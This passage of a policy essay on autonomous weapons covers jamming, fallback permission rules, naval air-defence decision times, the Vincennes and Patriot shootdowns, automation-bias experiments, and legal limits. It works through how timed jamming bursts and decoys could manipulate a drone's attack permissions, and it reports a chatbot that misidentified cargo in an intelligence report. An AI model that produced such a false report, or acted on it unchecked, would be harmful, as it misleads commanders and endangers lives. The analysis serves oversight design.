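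However, the cable can snag on an obstacle, and it can tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. Jajcay found that several operators resisted using such drones. If the cable breaks, the drone loses contact with its operator, so designers still need to give it a default behavior, though it is needed less often.

The cost of cable increasingly limits its use. In 2025 Jajcay reported that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range. By 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, and Russia, which relies on it more, has suffered more from the increase. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, far less than a long cable. This difference pushes armies towards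 software that can finish an attack alone, even when a cable would give the pilot more control.

Satellite links are another way to counter jamming. Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that the Starlink network is almost impossible to jam. Russian forces used it too until they lost access. A link that resists jamming may still depend on an outside company, which can cause a failed release by ending the service.

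A weak link may be enough for a person to approve an attack. In 2018 Atherton, writing for C4ISRNET, described an American research programme called CODE, whose developers had to assume no more than 50 kilobits a second between a group of drones and their commander. Scharre told Atherton that this might allow a snapshot of a possible target about every other second. These pictures would be too infrequent for steering an FPV drone, but a supervisor could use them to approve or refuse an attack on a parked vehicle. A designer can therefore have software fly the drone, which removes the need for constant communication, and still require human consent for the attack.

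### Ten drones set to attack everything

The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently carried no antenna, so jamming its radio link would have been pointless. A Ukrainian supplier had described a test with an even wider engagement envelope in an account New Scientist published on 10 June 2026. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice from the Oxford Internet Institute, dates the test to two years before that account.

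In a trial, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine with no connection to an operator. They were to search an area and attack whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The supplier, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called the setting "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said his company had not repeated the trial.

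The account rests mainly on his word. *Line Crossed?* treats it as confirmation, while the German report *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (ntv, 2026) presents it as the manufacturer's claim. The second description is safer because Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also benefits from showing that the technology works, since he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. But a supplier has little obvious reason to invent a trial that his own government would probably have to disown.

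The deaths are harder to confirm than the flight. The drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must have come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone or soldiers who later reached the site. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video that investigators could use to reconstruct an attack.

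The test was at least technically possible. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system that could fly a stored mission without communications, finding and attacking targets within a set area. Its software can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, lorries and tanks, so a commander could in principle exclude some of these from attack. The settings used in the test reportedly excluded nothing. The drones could therefore hardly misidentify a target, and meeting the never requirement depended entirely on whether the commander was right about who was in the area. A Ukrainian scout, a villager who had stayed behind or a Russian trying to surrender would all have counted as targets.

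### Permissions that shrink quickly and return slowly

A link can also drop and return. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli discusses this problem in terms of the permission state, the set of actions that a weapon's software may take at a given moment without new human input. When jamming or smoke degrades the evidence behind a permission, the weapon should lose that permission immediately. Oktenli asks what evidence the weapon should need before regaining it.

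Under a symmetric rule, the weapon regains permission to attack as soon as its readings cross back over the threshold. A single clean position update or a brief return of the signal might restore it. If the readings hover around the threshold, the weapon may switch rapidly between being allowed and forbidden to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An enemy could cause this deliberately by switching a jammer on and off.

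Oktenli proposes that permissions should shrink at once but return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new approval. Engineers use the same idea in thermostats, which would otherwise keep switching on and off when a room was close to the chosen temperature.

Suppose a drone circles above a road while the enemy jams it in bursts. It may attack tanks only while its position data and its view of the target are reliable. Under the asymmetric rule, if it loses this permission, it regains it only after both have been reliable for 15 seconds in a row.

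| Time | Jammer | Symmetric rule | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 seconds | On | No attack | No attack |
| 20–24 seconds | Off | May attack | No attack, four clean seconds |
| 24–44 seconds | On | No attack | No attack, count returns to zero |
| 44–48 seconds | Off | May attack | No attack, four clean seconds |
| 48–60 seconds | On | No attack | No attack, count returns to zero |
| 60–75 seconds | Off | May attack | No attack, count reaches 15 |
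| After 75 seconds | Off | May attack | May attack |

Under the symmetric rule, the drone may attack during each of the two four-second gaps that the enemy leaves in its jamming in the first minute. An enemy who has placed a decoy on the road can time those gaps so that the decoy is in view. The asymmetric rule keeps the drone from attacking in either gap, but it also gives a real tank another 15 seconds to escape after the jamming stops at 60 seconds. A longer wait would make a wrongful release less likely but a failed release more likely.

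Several clean readings in a row are stronger evidence that a sensor has recovered than a single one. Suppose a damaged sensor still produces a clean reading in 20 per cent of seconds, a healthy sensor does so in 95 per cent, and the initial chance that the sensor has recovered is 10 per cent. One clean second raises that chance to about 35 per cent, and three in a row raise it to about 92 per cent. But this assumes that errors are independent from one second to the next. An enemy who feeds the drone a false satellite position can do so for 15 seconds as easily as for one, in which case only a check from a different kind of source will help.

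Oktenli also wants each regained permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the drone regains permission to attack one tank and its tracker then switches to another vehicle, the permission should end. Otherwise, a weapon could get permission based on good evidence about one object and then attack another.

The evidence that such rules work is still thin. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a related system with four levels of authority: full autonomy, slower movement, a return to base, and switching off the motors. In 350 simulated runs, the vehicle took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent under a simple on-off threshold.

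These results come from Oktenli's own simulations. The proposed next step is 75 runs with a small wheeled robot built from $484 worth of parts. In that experiment, an unsafe action is a command to move or turn faster than the current level allows. A good result would be useful evidence that the robot keeps within its limits, but it would not show that an armed drone can tell a tank from a tractor after jamming.

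### A sanctuary for the jammer

Oktenli considers the objection that if interference takes away a drone's permission to attack, the enemy can jam continuously and create an area where no such drone will attack it. He replies that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jammer, because the drone would still have poor evidence and would act on it.

His alternative is to decide before the mission which lesser permissions the drone keeps if it is jammed. It might no longer be allowed to attack but could still navigate, track a target, move to a better position, relay data or return to a chosen area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agreed about them, but need outside confirmation for others. The drone would lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence had failed. For instance, if the radio fails but the camera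 still shows the tank that the pilot chose, the drone may have good reason to finish its attack.

This reply reduces the harm of holding fire but does not remove it, because a drone that keeps watching an artillery piece does not stop it from shelling people. But the drone is rarely the only weapon available. Jajcay found that the vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone, had already hit. A mortar shell cost less than $100, compared with about $500 for a drone sortie, and could not be jammed. If a jammed drone can pass on the target's position once it regains contact, the failed release may delay the attack by only a few minutes.

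A jammer also grounds friendly drones nearby, and its transmissions can reveal its location, so the area it protects may not stay protected for long. An investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had targeted nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare systems in March and April 2026.

Short bursts of jamming are a greater problem for the asymmetric rule. The rule is meant to stop the enemy from choosing when the drone may fire, but it can make it easier for the enemy to stop the drone from firing at all. In the example, a one-second burst every 15 seconds would leave only 14 clean seconds between bursts, so the drone would never regain permission to attack. The jammer would transmit less than 7 per cent of the time, which makes it cheaper to run and harder to find. Under the symmetric rule, the drone could still attack 93 per cent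 of the time despite the same bursts.

Designers could reduce this problem by counting good evidence over a longer period instead of restarting the count after each interruption. For example, requiring 40 clean seconds out of the last 45 would defeat the one-second bursts, because only three of those seconds would be bad. The rule would still keep the drone from attacking during the four-second gaps in the earlier timeline. The enemy would have to jam for longer, which takes more resources and reveals more about the enemy.

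In Oktenli's proposal, the waiting period depends on the weapon. A drone circling near a village can wait 15 seconds or even several minutes, because letting a tank escape is usually less serious than killing a family in a car. A short-range defensive system under attack by many missiles at once needs a different rule, since the missiles may arrive before the waiting period ends.

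## Short decision times and the human veto

A ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to decide, even if every link works. A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon. If the antenna is 15 metres above the sea and the missile is at five metres, the radar can first detect it about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 83 seconds later. At 1,000 metres a second, it takes 25 seconds. If twelve of these faster missiles arrive together, an officer who has to approve each shot has about two seconds for each.

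The real limit is tighter, because an interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose the ship has to destroy a missile at least five kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second takes five seconds to fly that far. A fast missile covers five kilometres in that time, so the ship has to fire while the missile is still ten kilometres away.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
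|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 83 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time before the ship has to fire | 62 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time to decide on each of twelve | 5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

Better equipment on the ship adds little warning time. Doubling the antenna's height extends the horizon to about 32 kilometres, which gives the crew seven more seconds against a fast missile.

### Automatic modes

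Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence and works only over the final kilometre or two of a missile's approach. A fast missile crosses 1.5 kilometres in a second and a half, which is too little time for anyone to approve the shot. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic.

Aegis, which links the radars, computers and missiles on many US warships, and Patriot, which defends bases and cities on land, reach much farther. Their crews can require a person to approve each engagement, or let the system fire at anything that meets preset criteria unless somebody stops it. The automatic modes exist for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one missile at a time. The case for pre-delegating nuclear air defence was similar, because a bomber would have been in range only briefly.

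Leaving an automatic weapon off can be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules making clear that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

Moving from consent to veto changes the result whenever the operator runs out of time. Suppose the software labels 200 objects as missiles, but half of them are aircraft. The operator has time to judge only 40 of every 100, and judges 95 per cent of those correctly.

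| What the software labelled a missile | Fired on under consent | Fired on under veto |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real missiles | 38 | 98 |
| 100 friendly or civilian aircraft | 2 | 62 |

The operator is equally skilled in both columns, so the difference comes from the 60 objects in each row that the operator never finished judging. The default decides what happens to those objects, as it does when a link fails, so the same rule applies. Veto does less harm only if the odds that an unjudged object is a real missile exceed the ratio of the harm from shooting down an aircraft to the harm from letting a missile through. That may be true during a massed attack in open war, but it is much less likely in a busy peacetime sky.

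The choice of mode matters less when the operator has more time. If the operator could finish 90 of every 100 judgements, the two modes would differ on only ten objects in each row.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, a US crew made the opposite error. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's airlines shared with its air force. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus. All 290 people aboard died, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports.

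The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's surviving data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | Ship's recorded data | What some of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, nearly 13,000 feet at firing | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
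| Identification signal | A code that any aircraft might use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. After that, several people were sure they were watching an F-14.

The investigators never fully explained the altitude error. One petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what he expects. The investigators also thought he might have read out the range and been misheard. Another crew member kept thinking of the figure 7,800 feet, which was the falling airliner's altitude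 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Some people had doubts. One officer on the Vincennes called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, people were shouting that the aircraft was an airliner, and their captain had judged it no threat to his ship.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, put the true decision time at under a minute because Rogers was occupied with the gunboats. Rogers had asked for permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten away, a delay of roughly a minute and a half at its speed. Checking the altitude again during that time might have saved the airliner, but nobody did.

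Rogers also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the captain objects. Crist noted that this made Rogers depend even more on what his anti-air officer told him. That officer had a readout in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing. He passed on the shouted reports without checking the readout, and later said he had no reason to doubt the people making them.

The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It also found no negligence by Navy personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle.

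Fogarty's superiors disagreed about the altitude error. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing and had not answered any warnings. A climbing aircraft can also attack, which supports Crowe's view, but a steady climb was one of the few facts that pointed to an airliner. The unanswered warnings were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because some went out on a military channel, addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

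Crowe's recommendations focused on the displays. The large screens that Rogers used could not show changes in altitude, so he or his officers had to look at a separate small readout. Crowe wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and crucial information to be kept apart from the rest. Crist proposed that the Navy build stress into its battle simulations, and the Navy later funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. Crist also sent the anti-air officer a letter of censure, which the defence secretary withdrew.

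Aegis measured Flight 655's altitude correctly, but that alone does not show that the crew should have trusted the machine. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. An automatic mode set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached without answering would also have shot down the flight.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot crews made the reverse mistake by trusting the machine when it was wrong. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission, killing both airmen. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was heading for them.

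According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's identification signal, possibly because its own equipment had failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

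The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired a HARM at a Patriot radar that had apparently locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery had been keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution after the first shootdown. When headquarters told it to bring them to "ready", the system was in automatic mode with a false target on its screen, and it fired. If that account is right, the order to prepare the launchers was enough to make them fire, because a weapon under human veto needs no further order once it is ready.

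The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that crews operated the system in a largely automatic way, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But ballistic missiles attacked areas that Patriot was defending only nine times, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or only about one per 20,000 sorties. But if the batteries engaged each of the nine missiles once, two of their eleven engagements were against their own side.

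The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. It also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that air defence units did not share enough information.

The two cases seem to call for opposite attitudes, since the sailors should have trusted their data more and the Patriot crews should have trusted theirs less. A crew cannot adopt both, but it can check the most important fact against a source that does not share the suspected fault. The Vincennes crew only had to look at a readout to do this. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed a few more seconds and a better view of the airspace from other units.

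### Experiments on human checking

Experiments suggest that people are poor at overruling a machine, particularly when the evidence is hard to see. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 558 participants. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then said which mark one of the images had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

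The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent afterwards. Committing to an answer before hearing the advice mostly did not protect them from being swayed by it.

A second set of experiments varied the time available. Defense One (2026) reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, found people relying on AI with less and less scrutiny, which they called "cognitive surrender". In their three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot,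 participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when its answers were right and 15 points lower when they were wrong.

The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot restored some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a wrong one still made them less accurate. The third experiment paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, which improved performance but did not remove the effect. This is a problem for designers, because the same reliance that helps a hurried operator when the machine is right does harm when it is wrong.

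Neither set of experiments used trained air-defence crews, and solving reasoning puzzles is very different from monitoring a radar screen. The random advice was also worse than that of any system an army would knowingly buy, and participants had little chance to find out how bad it was. Training could help, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, and part of its training was to trust the system.

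The safety a veto adds depends on how often people catch the system's errors. Suppose a system wrongly classifies one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If operators catch 90 per cent of those errors, the rate of wrongful release falls to one in 10,000. In the second experiment, participants kept roughly a third of their answers when the robot disagreed. If operators catch only a third of the errors, the rate falls only to one in 1,500. A designer who assumed a 90 per cent catch rate when the true rate was a third would underestimate the rate of wrongful release nearly sevenfold.

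### The false report about a Chinese ship

Machine errors can also reach commanders in an ordinary written report. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that this had happened in the spring, during the war with Iran. A report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, circulated across the US military.

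Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces much of CNN's account. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN's text.

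Feng (2026) reports in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that the analyst used AI twice, first using a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then using AI to turn the findings into a report. Because the report looked professional, readers may have assumed that a person had weighed the evidence. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

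One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is one anonymous person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The evidence that the operation was close to happening is much stronger, since several sources described the preparations.

A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, so officials had far more time than the crew of the Vincennes, and they eventually used some of it. The operation also needed people to carry it out, and those people could still stop. If a weapon that fires unless a human vetoes it had received the same false identification, somebody would have had to discover the error in time to veto the attack. The case is known because officials caught the mistake, so it doesn't show how many similar mistakes have gone unnoticed.

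The pressure to work faster comes from policy as well as from the enemy. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, it aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that speed becomes dangerous when it comes before verification.

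### Minutes under launch on warning

A president responding to a nuclear attack has more time than an air-defence crew. But under launch on warning, a state has to fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, so a US president might have less than ten minutes to decide once officers have assessed the warning. Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, points out that in other nuclear crises leaders might have days or weeks.

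AI could lengthen or shorten the time for this decision, depending on how people use the minutes it saves. Suppose officers need five minutes to assess a warning and AI reduces that to one. If nothing else changes, the president gains four minutes to decide. But planners might use those minutes to launch sooner, or a rival might respond by speeding up its own forces. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement and present commanders with ready-made options.

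Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster but could also, under some conditions, produce more false signs of an attack. Lin's main example is the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape got into the live US warning computers and someone had to look beyond the data to recognize the mistake. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have declared the attack real.

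How far this argument applies depends on where the AI gets its data. If it reads only the computer that is running the tape, it cannot detect the mistake, however good it is. If it also receives reports directly from the radars and satellites, it could notice that they show nothing, much as officers did in 1979 when they went back to the sensors.

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough either. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still be "in the loop" but would have only the information the system provided. Captain Rogers was in a similar position in 1988, although his information came through other people. Lin also points to automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to computers, and the experiments with the robot and the chatbot support that concern.

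Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear work, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether it was right, and a remedy if the AI fails. Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, but judging an attack under launch on warning meets hardly any, because the stakes are extremely high, there is almost no time for review, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

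Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but concludes that the risks of making nuclear decisions much faster, or with less human involvement, probably outweigh the benefits. He is especially worried about false confidence, because AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems may shape what leaders believe without their knowing it, and in a real crisis they may have no time to ask. He therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The report on the Chinese ship, which circulated the spring after his article appeared, is close to what he described. A disclosure on its first page might have led somebody to check the cargo before the planes took off.

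The Pentagon's current priorities make this indirect route the more immediate concern. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" there, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it for intelligence and planning in operations against Iran. A nuclear decision would draw on some of the same intelligence.

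Horowitz suggests that the dangers of AI may make leaders more careful about where they use it, in which case AI would not necessarily make escalation more likely. The Pentagon's slower pace on nuclear uses is consistent with this, but it could also reflect a preference for easier projects.

The best-known argument for delay comes from the false alarm of 26 September 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that sunlight reflecting off clouds misled Soviet warning equipment into reporting five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the warning as a malfunction because he thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike and ground radars had not confirmed them. Those radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, so faster computing would not have produced the radar evidence any sooner. Petrov was not deciding whether to launch,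 and a single lucky judgement cannot show how often officers would get it right. But the episode shows why waiting a few minutes for a second kind of sensor can be more useful than processing the first sensor's data faster.

A state can also reduce its need for speed by changing its forces. Lin notes that getting rid of missiles in fixed silos would remove the pressure to launch them before they are destroyed, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. The country would then depend more on submarines, which can wait because an enemy cannot find them. Lin and Shanahan warn that AI combined with better sensors might one day locate the submarines. Leaders could then lose hours of decision time, even if nobody had connected AI to a warning system.

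## Rules and technical limits on delegated engagement

A commander who cannot count on a working link or enough time to decide has to control an autonomous weapon mostly before launch. Designers can build limits into the weapon, and governments can forbid some uses altogether. These measures are all forms of negative control, and most cause some failed releases.

### Limits on area, time and targets

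The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of that December, calls on states to restrict a weapon's autonomous attacks by type of target, duration, area and number. Under the draft, the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

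Because of the "and/or", a weapon that an operator can switch off by radio would satisfy the draft, even though the operator could not reach it if an enemy jammed the link. An onboard timer would still work during jamming.

Jamming affects time limits less than area limits, because a drone needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. To stay inside an area it needs an accurate position, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. Designers can allow for this by moving the boundary inward. If the drone's position may be wrong by 300 metres, a square with sides of two kilometres shrinks to one with sides of 1.4 kilometres, which removes about half the area where the drone could find a target. A time limit also works as a rough boundary, even if the drone's navigation is wrong. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with two minutes of authority left can travel about 3.3 kilometres.

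A list of permitted targets still limits a weapon when its radio is jammed, though decoys can fool the weapon. Deciding what to put on the list is harder. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A house or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location or the way an army uses it, and software can rarely judge that from a picture.

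The Red Cross rule would have barred autonomous drones from striking the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the soldiers whom ten quadcopters reportedly hunted near Bakhmut. It would also bar them from striking an ordinary lorry full of shells or a squad of infantry about to attack. An army could still hit the lorry or the squad with drones whose pilots choose the target, but only where the pilots have a link to the drone.

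| Measure | What it prevents | Cost to the always requirement | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Attacks in the wrong place | Targets beyond the boundary escape | Weak if the enemy can fake the drone's position |
| Expiring authorisation | Attacks after the situation has changed | Targets found late escape | Works from a clock on board |
| Restricted target types | Attacks on the wrong kind of object | Unlisted targets escape | Works, though decoys can defeat it |
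| Limit on the number of attacks | Repetition of one mistake | Low if the crew can send more weapons | Works |
| Self-deactivation | Attacks or explosions after the mission | Low if the timer allows for delays | Works if a timer triggers it |
| Coded activation | Use by thieves, captors and unauthorised soldiers | Low if the code comes with the order | Works if the crew enters it before launch |

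Most of these measures guard against wrong engagements by a weapon that an authorised person launched, whereas a code guards against misuse by people. An expiring authorisation helps with both, since a thief who cannot renew it cannot use a stolen drone as an autonomous weapon after it runs out.

### Codes for drones

A permissive action link (PAL) for drones would avoid one of the worst problems with nuclear locks, which is that an attack on communications may stop the code from arriving. The drone's crew can enter the code before take-off, as pilots already do with the PIN on Ukraine's VGI-9 module.

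The large number of weapons makes unlock codes difficult to manage. A single code for a whole brigade is easy to distribute, but anyone who captured one notebook could then unlock every drone. Separate codes are safer, though someone has to deliver the right one with each drone. If one code in 200 is wrong or missing, an army that makes 1,000 attacks a day loses five of them, far fewer than it loses to jamming.

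A code could also protect the engagement envelope. The commander would sign a file that sets the area, period and permitted targets, using a digital signature that only the commander's key can produce. The drone would not arm if anyone had altered the file. A frightened crew could launch within the envelope but could not change the setting to "attack everything". However, if the enemy had moved two kilometres since the commander signed, the crew would have to ask for a new file, and the link to headquarters might be down. A signature also would not help if the commander had approved a reckless envelope.

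### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also protect it against tampering and hacking, and give it controls that trained operators can readily understand.

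The directive requires a weapon to stop or get further input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended.

Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Each time, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must agree. Several kinds of weapon do not need this review, including supervised defences such as Phalanx and Patriot. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

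The directive's word "appropriate" leaves most of the balance between "always" and "never" to commanders. In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, the United States explained that the term is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every situation, and that a person can exercise judgement over the use of force without controlling the weapon by hand. Suppose one commander makes a drone's operator approve every shot. Another, with the same drone, studies the map, judges that a valley contains only enemy vehicles, and lets the drone attack any vehicle it finds there for two hours. Both have exercised judgement, and the directive's general wording does not settle which of them exercised enough.

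The requirement to stop has the same weakness, because the commander chooses the limits. If the drones near Bakhmut had belonged to the United States, they could have attacked everything in their area without violating this part of the directive, as long as they stayed there and finished on time. Any prohibition on the attack would have had to come from other parts, such as the duty to follow the law of war.

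The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update is meant to keep up with AI and ensure that the military adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on a Washington Post investigation. Unless the government has since replaced the directive, the 2023 text remains in force.

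In a letter about the directive, US senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops (Gallego 2026). He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to turn allies against American bases and flights. This question matters because the risk gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to avoid wrongful releases. An army that loses its bases after one bad strike will fail to carry out many later orders.

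### A five-second minimum

A directive is easy to revise, so ARI, the American policy group, wants Congress to set a minimum decision time in law. Its April 2026 proposal would require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. ARI argues that Congress has to act soon because weapons gain supporters once they are in production, and armies plan around them.

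The five-second rule would be a small burden in most drone attacks. For an army making 1,000 attacks a day, it would take about 83 minutes of operators' time in total. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so the operator only has to look slightly earlier. Operators could not follow the rule against a missile that crosses Phalanx's whole range in a second and a half, which explains the exclusion.

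It is less clear how much five seconds would achieve. The crew of the Vincennes had more than three minutes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one, and both made fatal mistakes. ARI itself warns that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when operators are rushed and inclined to trust the machine. The result also depends on whether the weapon needs the operator's consent to fire or fires when the five seconds run out unless the operator vetoes it.

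Jamming makes the waiver the most important part of the proposal. If a pilot chooses a tank and the link then fails, a person has already made the decision, so a sensible version of the rule would let the software finish the attack. But if a drone has to find a new target after losing its link, no one can have five seconds to review it. The commander must either accept a failed release or sign a waiver. If each waiver lapsed after a day and had to state a reason, someone would at least have to weigh the risk of a failed release against the risk of a wrongful one each time.

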